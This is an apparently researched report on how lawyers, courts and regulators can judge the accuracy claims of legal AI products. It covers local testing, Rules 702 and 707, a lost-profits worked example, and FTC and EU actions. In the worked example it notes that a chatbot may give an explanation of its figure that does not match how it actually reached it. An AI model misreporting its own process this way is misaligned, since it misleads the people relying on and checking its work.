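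Without search, a model may have learned only the older law, as o3's mistake about *Chevron* showed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, only one of the fifteen models correctly answered a multiple-choice question about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling. Four of the ten hardest written questions asked for an exact article of a 2022 statute on conciliation.

Search helps a model answer questions about a statute only if it finds the right version. Xu and colleagues note that several versions of Chinese statutes circulate online and that search results easily mix them up. Their benchmark therefore dates each version, covering 306 national statutes in 424 versions. A typical question asks for the text of Article 1 of a law as it stood on 26 April 2023. Even DeepSeek-R1, one of the better models at this task, sometimes gave the text of a different version, often an outdated one.

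A test without dates can also mark a model unfairly. The deposit answer in *Place Matters* may be an example, because older versions of the California statute put the 21-day deadline in subsection (g)(1), as the model did. The model may have learned an earlier numbering rather than misremembered the current one.

### How to run a small local test

A law firm, court or legal aid office can test a product on its own law with about 100 questions. One reasonable mix is:

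| Type of question | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary problems under local law | 50 |
| Problems affected by a recent change in the law | 20 |
| Problems involving another place or level of court | 15 |
| Questions about law that does not exist | 15 |

The test then has eight steps.

1. **Choose the questions.** Take them from closed files or real enquiries, and remove anything that identifies a client. Match the mix of subjects to the intended use, and include local as well as national law, since the Sydney results differed so much between the two. If the public will use the product, keep some questions in a layperson's words, including any mistaken assumptions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that such wording may cause more hallucinations, and that a model is likely to accept a user's mistaken premise and build on it.

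2. **Date the law.** Pick a date, such as 1 December 2026, and save the official text of every relevant provision as it stood that day. For each recent change, write one problem in which the events happened before it and one in which they happened after. The old rule often still governs earlier events, so a product that always applies the newest law should fail some of these questions.

3. **Vary the place and the court.** Ask the same question about a neighbouring state where the answer differs. For accidents and contracts that involve two states, swap the states' roles, as Klerman and Spamann did, because this exposes a product that always chooses the home state. Include a point on which a lower court and the highest court disagree. Leave the place out of a few questions to see whether the product asks for it.

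4. **Ask about law that does not exist.** One question could ask how much notice a landlord must give under the state's "Tenant Pet Protection Act" when there is no such act. Another could ask for a statutory limit on a fee that the state does not regulate. The right answer is that no such law exists. Before relying on that answer, a lawyer must search statutes, regulations, local rules and case law. The test also needs questions about obscure laws that do exist, or a product could do well by answering "no law" whenever it is unsure.

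5. **Have local lawyers write the answer key.** Two lawyers should answer each question independently before seeing the product's response. Each should give a conclusion, the controlling authority with its exact section or page, and any acceptable alternatives. If they cannot agree, drop the question or accept both answers. Careful review matters, because the Colombian reviewers edited 93% of the questions they approved and still missed an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

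6. **Run the product as its users would.** Use the version and search settings that they will have, and start a new conversation for each question. Ask each question three times. Mark the first answer, since that is what a user would normally see, and record whether the other two agree with it.

7. **Mark each part of the answer separately.** The lawyers should record whether the conclusion is right, whether the law comes from the right place and date, and whether the cited authority supports the answer. They should not know which product wrote it. Use written answers, not multiple choice.

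8. **Report the numbers with their uncertainty.** If the product gets 90 of 100 questions right, the margin of error is about 6 points. Report each type of question separately too, but treat those results as a search for problems. A product that makes no mistakes on 15 questions could still have a true error rate of up to about 18% on questions of that type. Keep the questions private, and test again with new ones when the vendor changes the model or the legislature changes the law.

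## Deciding in court whether a score proves reliability

When a party cites a model's exam score, the judge will rarely have a local test of the product to compare it with. The score's value as evidence depends on the model's role in the case. A party may offer the model's output as evidence, someone may have used the model to research a filing, or the judge may want to use it in chambers.

| Use of the model | Example | What someone has to establish | What a score could bear on |
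|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A party offers a model's estimate of lost profits | The party must show that the method is reliable and fits the case | Whether the model can do tasks like those in the test |
| Research for a filing | A lawyer files a brief that a model helped to write | The signer must have made a reasonable inquiry into the law | Whether the firm chose a sensible tool |
| The judge's own work | A judge has a model summarise the parties' arguments | The judge must make the decision and answer for it | Whether the court should allow the tool for that task |

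A litigant might use a chatbot for legal research, then ask the court to accept its statement of contract law because the chatbot passed the bar exam. That statement is legal argument, and US courts generally don't take evidence on what US law is. Judges read the statutes and cases themselves, and usually exclude even a law professor's testimony about them. Foreign law is different, because Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 44.1 lets a judge consider any relevant material on it, admissible or not. A judge could therefore consider a model's answer about French contract law, but would learn more from the article of the French code that the answer cites.

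### Why lawyers must check authorities however accurate the tool is

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11, anyone who signs a filing certifies, based on their own reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims have support in existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The rule also covers people without lawyers, such as the litigant whose filings led to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court in New York explained that lawyers must at least read what they rely on, and so confirm that the authorities exist and are valid.

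A tool's accuracy rate can't replace that inquiry, because the rate describes many citations and the certificate covers only the ones in this brief. If a tool gets 99 citations in 100 right, only reading the cases will show which is wrong. The signer can read them more cheaply than anyone else. If the signer doesn't, the opponent and the court both have to, and the opponent's client pays for the time.

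A partner doesn't reread every case an experienced associate cites, but the associate has read the cases, can answer questions about them and has a licence to lose. A tool with a better record than the associates therefore doesn't automatically deserve the same trust. If a model did the research and nobody opened the cases, no person has made the inquiry that Rule 11 requires. A model with search may have opened them, but the *Legal Research Bench* tests showed that it can still give a bad source.

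Accuracy matters for work that stays inside the firm. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association says that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not have to reread every contract it summarises. For court papers, the association tells lawyers to review the output, including the citations, and correct any errors.

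After an error, a good score may help a lawyer explain why the firm bought the tool, and a judge could consider that when choosing a sanction. But the score does not show that anyone read the cited case. According to the law firm Baker Botts, Judge Leonie Brinkema said in June 2026 that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, did not plan to issue special orders on AI, but that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions. Lawyers had a duty to check their citations before chatbots existed, so a court can enforce it without deciding how good any model is.

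### When the judge uses a model

The guidance for judges in England and Wales lists summarising long texts as a potentially useful task for AI, but recommends against using it for legal analysis or for research that the judge cannot verify independently. It also holds judges personally responsible for material produced in their name. The US federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 cautions against delegating decisions to AI and recommends independently verifying its output. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026), written for the litigation software company Everlaw, summarises a panel of three judges. It favours practical safeguards in chambers over blanket bans and treats human judgment and final accountability as non-negotiable.

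A score could help a court choose between two tools for a task that someone will check anyway. If the task is summarising submissions, the court would want a test that counts the arguments each tool leaves out, which a bar exam doesn't do.

Some judges have consulted models openly. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". He explained the experiment in a separate opinion, and the court decided the case on another ground. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked three models ten times each for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained". The answers varied in wording but were similar in substance.

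A consistent answer can still be wrong. Comparing the models' answers with a survey of English speakers would be a relevant check. Bar exam results would not help, because the exam does not test how ordinary people use words.

US rules of judicial conduct generally forbid judges to investigate the facts of a case on their own. A judge who asks a chatbot what profit margin bakeries usually earn may therefore be relying on information that the parties never had a chance to challenge, even if the chatbot's answer is accurate.

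### Rule 702 and the known error rate

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony. The party offering an expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods; and
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

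The rule applies in full when an expert uses a model to reach a conclusion. An accountant who relies on a chatbot's calculation to testify that lost profits were $400,000 has to show that the chatbot's method was reliable.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors judges may consider when deciding whether a scientific method is reliable. They include whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has undergone peer review and publication, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant field generally accepts it. The Court called the inquiry flexible, and in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) it extended the judge's gatekeeping role to all expert testimony, including testimony based on experience.

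Under *Daubert*, a court examines the method that produced the evidence, so the relevant error rate is how often the model gets this kind of analysis wrong when someone uses it as the party did. An exam score of 90% implies a 10% error rate only for exam questions. The score can still appear to answer most of the court's questions, because the exam is a test, someone may have published the result in a journal, and the score gives an error rate.

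Even an accuracy rate for the right task can mislead if it combines different kinds of error. Suppose a party offers a program that detects forged signatures, and the program correctly classified 90% of the signatures in a test. If one signature in ten was forged, a program that labeled every signature genuine would also score 90%, without detecting a single forgery. A judge should therefore ask for both the share of forgeries missed and the share of genuine signatures wrongly flagged.

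The "more likely than not" standard requires a party to show a probability above 50% that the method is reliable for this use. A score of 90% is the share of exam questions the model answered correctly, so a party can't meet the standard by arguing that 90% exceeds 50%. A model could earn that score when there is almost no evidence that it can calculate lost profits. A court could also be nearly certain that a method is wrong one time in three, and exclude it for that reason.

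### How courts have treated claims that AI is reliable

In *J.G. v. New York City Department of Education* (2024), a law firm that had won a special education case asked a federal court in Manhattan to order the city to pay its fees. To support its hourly rates, the firm cited ChatGPT's answers about reasonable rates. Judge Paul Engelmayer called this "utterly and unusually unpersuasive". The firm had not identified what information ChatGPT relied on, or shown that all of it was real. He advised the firm to leave ChatGPT out of future fee requests "barring a paradigm shift in the reliability of this tool", which allows for a better-supported argument about a later model.

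The judge was deciding how much weight to give ChatGPT's answers in a fee dispute, not ruling on Rule 702. The case still helps answer an argument that relies only on an exam score, because a score would not have supplied the missing information about where the rates came from.

*Matter of Weber* (2024), from a New York court that handles estates and trusts, is closer to a dispute over a damages model. An expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his calculation of a trust's losses. He could not remember what he had asked it, name its sources or explain how it worked. The judge typed an investment question into Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different answers, all around $950,000. The court also asked Copilot about its reliability, and the reply was that experts should verify its output before anyone used it in court.

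The judge decided that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that such evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing. Under *Frye*, the older test that New York still uses, a scientific method must be generally accepted in its field. The expert had said his field accepted the use of AI but cited nothing to support this. The court also found other faults in his damages figures, so his use of Copilot was not the only reason for the outcome.

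An ordinary investment formula with fixed inputs should give one answer, so the variation among the three answers was a reason to ask how Copilot had reached each figure, and the expert could not explain that. The differences were well under 1% and would hardly matter in a settlement negotiation. A spreadsheet that gave the same wrong total every time would be worse.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, discussed *Weber* together with *State v. Puloka*, another *Frye* ruling. In *Puloka* (2024), a Washington State judge in a murder case excluded a phone video that the defence had enhanced with AI software, because the defence had not shown that forensic video analysts accepted the technique. The software's popularity with film-makers did not help the defence, because film-makers want a video to look clear, while a court needs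 to know whether the added detail was really there.

Two federal rulings from 2025 show that whether a court admits an expert's evidence can depend on how the expert used a language model. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a Minnesota case about a law on deepfakes (realistic fake recordings), an expert on misinformation used GPT-4o while preparing a declaration that cited two nonexistent academic articles. The judge excluded the declaration. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, a New York case about a tool whose head had come off, the expert wrote his report and then asked ChatGPT a question to confirm his opinion. The judge let him testify because his opinion rested on his own experience and nothing suggested that ChatGPT had made it less reliable.

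None of these five rulings depended on a benchmark. The judges looked at what the user had asked the model, what information it had worked from and whether a person could defend the result.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 regulates witnesses, but a party may try to offer a model's output without an expert. An employee could run a program, print the answer and testify only to having done so. According to the National Law Review, the printout might then be admitted under the rules on relevance and authenticity without a real hearing on reliability. An opponent can object that Federal Rule of Evidence 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions based on specialised knowledge, but whether that rule covers a printout is debatable.

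The Advisory Committee proposed to close this gap with a new Rule 707, which it approved for public comment in May 2025. The draft applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, when the same conclusion would have to satisfy Rule 702 if it came from a witness. It exempted "simple scientific instruments".

In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), who chairs the committee, counts 59 written comments on the draft by the February deadline. Only three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it subject to changes, and 27 opposed it.

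The Department of Justice opposed Rule 707 altogether. It argued that existing rules already cover AI evidence and that the new rule "is likely to create problems where few problems currently exist" (quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). The American Bar Association also called the rule redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

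The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) raised a different objection. It supported the draft's goals but argued that the text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable AI evidence. Parties could take a rule that sets out how to admit a model's output without an expert as encouragement to try it.

Supporters thought the problem already existed, and a federal public defender told the committee that defenders were seeing this kind of evidence in their cases. She distinguished between a program that copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, and an AI tool that then infers relationships from the messages. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often functions like expert testimony, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*. Lawyers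 disagreed about whether an expert should always be necessary or whether unbiased validation tests could be enough.

Both sides agreed that courts should exclude unreliable AI evidence, but they disagreed mainly over whether judges already have the means to do so. The committee's example of the gap is a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. If judges consistently required an expert in that situation, the rule would add little, but nobody has published a count of how often they require one.

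### The May 2026 redraft

The committee considered three new versions in May 2026. One required an expert to establish reliability before trial, and the strictest required an expert at trial as well. Members preferred a middle version, which replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for simple instruments and writes Rule 702's four requirements into the text. The party offering the evidence would have to give reasonable notice. The rule would not apply to facts a judge can accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps.

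Under this version, the party must "ordinarily" provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may rely on other proof. Professor Andrea Roth, who has advised the committee, reads "provide" as allowing a written statement from an expert, so the expert would not always have to testify.

A party with a benchmark score would want to use the exception for other proof. The committee's explanatory note lists "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error" as examples of what could qualify. Validation means testing a system under conditions like those in which people will rely on it. Under the note, judges should consider whether the tests resembled the case at hand and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system. A law exam usually won't resemble the case at hand, and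 the score may not come from an independent evaluation.

The note also says that if nobody can explain how a system works, the judge should usually find that the party has not proved the method reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. This compromise is sensible for language models because even their developers cannot fully trace how a model reached a particular answer. Doctors similarly rely on some drugs whose mechanism is uncertain, because trials have measured how well they work.

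The committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment yet. It planned to discuss the redraft with technical experts and practising lawyers in the autumn, along with a possible deepfake rule, which concerns whether a recording is genuine. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the October 2026 event as a chance to consider whether either rule is needed.

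That meeting has not produced a rule that courts can apply. No decision on Rule 707 had been widely reported by early December 2026, so a lawyer citing the draft should first check the October minutes. Law360's undated *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Even if the committee goes ahead, the redraft needs another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

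Rule 702 remains in force, and the redraft's note lists useful questions for applying it to AI. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* advises litigators to prepare validation and explanatory material whatever happens to Rule 707, because Rule 702's principles will probably shape any final rule.

### Ontario's approach

Ontario's civil rules address the duty to verify more directly than the US federal rules do. Since December 2024, they have required a lawyer who files a factum (a written argument) to certify that every authority listed in it is authentic. The requirement applies whether or not the lawyer used AI, which avoids disputes about which tools count as AI or how accurate they are. But the certificate covers only authenticity, so a lawyer could truthfully sign it for a factum that misdescribes the cases it cites.

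Canadian courts ask questions about expert evidence similar to those in *Daubert*. In *R. v. J.-L.J.* (2000), the Supreme Court of Canada used the *Daubert* factors, including the error rate, to assess a new scientific technique. Canadian judges also consider whether the evidence is necessary and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of misleading the jury or wasting time.

Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported in early November that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee had also drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected that month. The US committee identified the same two problems. A Canadian party relying on an exam score would already face the same basic question about reliability under existing case law.

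### Worked example: a damages analysis and a 90% exam score

A bakery orders an industrial oven, which arrives six months late. The bakery sues the supplier in federal court for the profit it would have made from the extra bread. Its owner uploads the sales records to a chatbot and asks for a damages analysis. The chatbot estimates extra sales of $150,000 a month, or $900,000 over the six months. It deducts 40% for ingredients and calculates lost profits of $540,000.

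The bakery offers the printout without an expert. Its lawyer tells the judge that the analysis is reliable because the model scored 90% on a law exam.

The printout contains an error that the judge does not yet know about. The bakery would have had to hire more staff to run the oven, at a cost of 25% of sales. It saved that money by not hiring them, and damages for lost profits normally exclude saved costs. The deduction should have been 65%, which leaves $315,000. The model might choose the right answer in an exam question about this rule. It still overstated the loss by $225,000, because the sales records did not include the staff and its output contained no question about them.

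The redraft would cover this printout because a forensic accountant who gave the same figure would have to satisfy Rule 702. The bakery would normally need an expert, so to proceed without one it would have to argue that its circumstances are exceptional. The judge could then consider the factors in the note.

**Were the inputs good enough?** One question in the note is whether the information that went into the system was sufficient, including whether its training data suits the people involved in the case. An exam supplies all the facts a candidate needs, so the score does not show whether the bakery's records were complete. It also doesn't show where the estimate of $150,000 a month came from, which may be the bakery's order book or something the model read about other bakeries. The bakery should produce every file and instruction it gave the model, along with its full accounts, and someone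 who knows the business should identify the source of each assumption. A list of costs would probably have exposed the missing wages.

**Has anyone validated the model in similar circumstances?** The exam tested legal rules, whereas this task involves accounts, forecasts and arithmetic. A model can be much better at one than the other, even within one subject. On the SARA tax cases, for example, GPT-4.1 did much better on yes-or-no questions than on exact amounts.

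A better test would use closed claims for lost profits. Suppose independent accountants choose 100 claims by small food businesses, agree on the right figure for each, and count the model as correct if its answer is within 5% of that figure. If the model is correct on 92, its error rate is 8%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The judge should also ask whether the errors tend to go in one direction. If all eight wrong figures were too high, the model would tend to favour whoever was claiming damages. If errors were equally likely in either direction, the chance of all eight being too high would be 1 in 256.

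**Can someone reproduce and audit the output?** The 90% score comes from an earlier session with different questions and is not a record of this one. The bakery should provide the full conversation, the model's exact version and settings, and any program or spreadsheet the model wrote. The supplier's accountant could then check each line and rerun the analysis several times, since answers can vary between runs, as the *Weber* judge's three did.

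**Has anyone independent evaluated it, and can the opponent get access?** If the developer ran the exam, the score is not independent evidence. A university's result would be more independent, but would still concern law questions. To test the model itself, the supplier needs access to the version the bakery's owner used, which the developer may retire before trial. The supplier should ask early for an order to preserve the bakery's records and, if possible, arrange its own tests before that version is gone.

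**Does the opponent know how and why the process works?** The note compares this with the disclosure required for a human expert. In federal civil cases, a hired expert's report must set out the opinions, the reasons for them and the information considered. An exam score contains none of this. If asked to explain its figure, the chatbot may give a plausible account of the calculation that doesn't match how it arrived at the figure. A spreadsheet with a formula for each step is more useful, because an accountant can check it without trusting the model's explanation.

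On these facts, the judge should exclude the printout under the redraft because the bakery has not shown that the model is reliable at calculating lost profits, even if the score is genuine. Under the current rules, the supplier should object that the printout is expert opinion without an expert, and the outcome should usually be the same.

The bakery could still prove its loss. A forensic accountant could use the model for a first draft, check the accounts, find the missing wages and testify to $315,000. The evidence would then be the accountant's opinion, which the supplier could test by cross-examination. If the bakery cannot afford an accountant, its owner may be able to testify herself, because US courts often let owners estimate their business's profits from what they know of it. She could use a chatbot to help with the arithmetic, but she would need to be able to explain and defend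 each number.

If the judge does admit the printout, the supplier should ask the judge to keep the exam score from the jury under Federal Rule of Evidence 403, which allows judges to exclude evidence that is much more likely to mislead than to help. Jurors could easily mistake "90%" for the chance that the bakery lost $540,000. A further precaution, suggested in the redraft's note, is to tell jurors that a machine can make mistakes and that they should not assume its output is reliable.

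## Checking providers' accuracy claims as a regulator

A court usually hears about an AI product's accuracy after someone has relied on the product. A regulator can ask for evidence earlier, while the provider is still advertising, and can ask about all the product's answers instead of a single disputed answer. Its powers depend on the law it enforces. Consumer protection law requires providers to have evidence for the claims they advertise. Product rules can set a standard whether or not the provider advertises. Licensing bodies decide who may offer legal services.

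### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Its best-known case about a legal AI product concerns DoNotPay, which charged $36 every two months for what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint* lists advertisements that promised "ironclad" demand letters and the power to sue anyone at the press of a button. The website also displayed praise attributed to the Los Angeles Times that came from a high-school student's opinion piece on the newspaper's site for young writers.

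The FTC alleged that DoNotPay never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. Its employees had not checked the quality and accuracy of most of its legal documents and advice, and it had hired no lawyers to check them. For an assault claim, the chatbot asked for a short phrase describing the incident, then produced a half-page letter demanding money. A lawyer who read a few of these letters would have seen the problem.

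DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order*, issued on 14 January 2025, required it to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. DoNotPay may not claim that its service performs like a lawyer unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". This means tests or other evidence that draw on the expertise of the relevant profession, were carried out objectively by qualified people, and used methods the profession generally accepts as giving accurate results. DoNotPay must also keep any test result or complaint that casts doubt on a claim until five years after it last makes that claim.

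A bar exam score would probably not meet this standard for a claim about demand letters. The profession accepts the exam as one check on human candidates, not as a test of whether a chatbot's letters are fit to send. Lawyers' marks on a random sample of customers' letters would be much better evidence. The order binds only DoNotPay, but other providers can read it as a guide to what the FTC expects.

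### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

The FTC's case against Workado is closer to the problem of exam scores because Workado had a real test result, though the case did not involve legal work. The company sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC, Complaint*, students in Norway built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

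Workado took its figure from the students' tests on academic text, although its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain-language writing. The students had also published results for non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. Workado ran no tests of its own on the kind of text its customers submitted. A legal vendor makes the same mistake if it advertises a research tool using the bar exam score of its underlying model.

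The FTC says that the detector would do "barely better than a coin toss" for customers who want to know whether a detector would flag their AI-written copy. That comparison is fair for those customers, but not for every use. If the 74.5% and 53.2% come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI passages, the model classified about 96% of the human passages correctly, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. A teacher worried about false accusations and a marketer worried about detection would therefore need different figures, and the advertised 98.3% was not the right figure for either of them.

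The FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC, Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, bans unsupported claims about the effectiveness of the company's detectors. It also includes a list of required records that a legal regulator could adapt. If Workado relies on a test, it must keep the test data, the reasons for choosing the method and the statistical analysis. It must also keep any documents on how it avoided overlap between training and test data, which address contamination, and on why the test data suit the product's expected uses, which address validation.

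Under the order, the FTC can inspect Workado's records but customers cannot, so outsiders have little to check. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, but it declined, replying that the duty to have evidence was enough. The proposed order, which the FTC described in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), would have required Workado to post a statement of its evidence online. The final order omits this requirement, although one of its definitions still refers to it.

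### Pieces Technologies' hallucination rate

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts summaries of patients' records for hospitals. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. These two limits are the same number, so a buyer could not tell how the claims differed without knowing how Pieces defined "critical" and "severe".

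The attorney general called the figures "likely inaccurate", but the settlement does not establish that they were wrong. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and stands by its rate. Pieces paid no money. It agreed to explain clearly in its advertising what its metrics mean or, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, to have an outside auditor substantiate them. The agreement runs for five years, but the attorney general can end it after one.

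Definitions matter as much for legal products, where a low hallucination rate may not count misdescribed cases. The number of outputs checked matters too. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. At a rate of one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries, about 54 would contain one. The total supports that rate only if someone read enough of the summaries to find the errors.

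### The FTC's approach in 2026

The FTC has since become more reluctant to restrict AI products themselves. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service that customers could have used to produce fake reviews. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a "dual approach", in which the FTC avoids penalising a tool for its possible misuse but still pursues false claims about what a product can do. The Workado order fits this approach. The commissioners approved it 3–0 under the chairman who had dissented in the Rytr case.

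In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems. It mainly targets companies that secretly steer a model's answers towards ideological or other goals, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that it treats ordinary hallucinations differently. An incorrect answer does not by itself break the law, but DiResta explains that a company may deceive customers if it misstates how likely errors are. A disclosure must also be prominent enough to change what customers expect, so a warning in the terms of service would not make up for a headline that promises "99.9% accurate legal answers".

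### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes duties even if a provider advertises nothing. The strictest cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. This category also includes similar tools for alternative dispute resolution, but not purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments. A research tool sold only to law firms generally falls outside the category, even if it uses the same model as a tool sold to courts.

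Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its life but doesn't set a number. The provider must state the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Other articles require the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, using data that suit its purpose and geographical setting. A US bar exam score would be poor evidence for a tool meant to help Portuguese judges apply Portuguese law.

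Providers of these court tools assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to approve the accuracy figure before sale. National authorities can demand the documentation and test data afterwards.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems. A court that buys a tool before then should write the same requirements into the contract. Anyone citing the date should check it in the current consolidated text of the Act.

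For products outside the high-risk category, regulators can use EU consumer law. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, authorities can require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. The regulator then doesn't have to prove that a chatbot's advertised accuracy is false.

### Bodies that license legal services

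A licensing body can act without measuring accuracy, because it first asks whether the provider may do legal work. The State Bar of California opened an investigation into DoNotPay in November 2021. According to the FTC's complaint, DoNotPay's chief executive promised two months later to stop calling the service a "robot lawyer", but the company continued to do so. The bar sent a cease-and-desist notice in June 2023, and DoNotPay said the same day that it had removed the phrase from its website and social media. The FTC found the phrase still in use there and in app stores months later, so a promise to change advertising is of little use unless someone checks the advertisements.

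In 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law as the first law firm there to provide its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. The regulator asked how the firm would check quality, protect confidential information and control hallucinations. Garfield's system cannot propose case law, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors are responsible for what it produces, and the firm must have insurance.

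Removing case law from the product avoids the need to prove a very low rate of invented cases. This suits debt claims, which usually depend on an invoice and a contract, but would not work for a research tool, whose purpose is to find authorities. Garfield could still get a date or an amount wrong, so the firm has to check for those errors.

### What to ask a provider for

Suppose a provider advertises a legal research tool with the line "Fewer than one answer in 1,000 contains an invented authority". A regulator could ask for the following, whatever law it enforces.

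1. The exact product that took the test. The provider should name the underlying model and version, the legal database, the settings and the test date, and state whether customers now receive the same version.

2. Results on unseen questions. Someone independent should write them after the model's training ended and keep them from the provider until the test. Real customer questions are even better if the provider has not used them to develop the product and has removed private information.

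3. A contamination check on any public benchmark it cites. A provider that licenses a model from another company may not know what was in the training data. It should ask the developer for a written answer, and if the developer refuses, the regulator should give the public score little weight.

4. Results on reworded questions and on questions with a changed rule. A lawyer should confirm the right answers, and the provider should report each score beside the original one.

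5. Results for each jurisdiction, with the number of questions. If a tool answers 931 of 950 California questions correctly but only 29 of 50 Ohio questions, its overall accuracy is 96%. An Ohio customer would get a wrong answer about two times in five.

6. A separate count for each type of error. Invented authorities, misdescribed authorities, outdated law, jurisdictional errors and omitted authorities need their own rates, and so do refusals to answer.

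7. Access for independent testers. They need the version that customers use, permission to publish the results, and the full answers from the provider's own test. Without the answers, nobody can check whether the provider marked them correctly.

The regulator should also ask for unfavourable results, as the FTC did in both orders. If a provider ran five tests and advertised the best result, the other four may show that it was luck.

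The evidence a regulator demands should match the provider's claim. A provider that says only "our tool helps you find cases faster" needs evidence about speed, and a changed-rule test would add nothing. A provider that promises accurate answers in all 50 states needs evidence of accuracy across all of them, which takes a lot of work to produce.

### The MMLU audit's recommendations and NIST's guidance

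The list overlaps with recommendations from the audit of MMLU. Reddy and Karmakar want regulators of high-stakes AI to require tests on uncontaminated or private questions, tests on reworded questions, a check for memorised questions and a standard disclosure of the method. They also argue that providers should publish a contamination analysis beside their scores, since the audit needed only public tools and modest fees.

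NIST's 2026 guidance is voluntary and more general. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the draft, AI 800-2, which covers how to choose a benchmark that fits the evaluation's purpose, run it, and analyse and report the results. NIST accepts that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. In comments on the draft, researchers at Princeton University called accuracy "necessary but insufficient" as an objective and urged NIST to cover reliability more fully.

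A second publication, AI 800-3, deals with statistics. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. The second figure has a larger margin of error, so one model's lead over another can be statistically significant on the benchmark but not on the wider range. A regulator should ask which of the two a provider means by "more accurate than our competitors", because customers nearly always need the second.

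NIST's statistical method can also separate differences in accuracy between questions from differences between repeated answers to the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On one set, the models did well on some questions and badly on others, but were fairly consistent on each question. On the other, results varied more when a model answered the same question again. If a legal product showed the first pattern, a regulator could warn customers about particular topics. The second pattern would mean that any answer might be wrong.

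The audit and NIST's statistics make up for each other's weaknesses. A margin of error, calculated with NIST's method, would have shown readers how little the audit's law result could support. But NIST's method would not reveal contamination. It assumes that the benchmark questions are a fair sample, so if a model had memorised them, its estimated accuracy on similar questions would also be too high.

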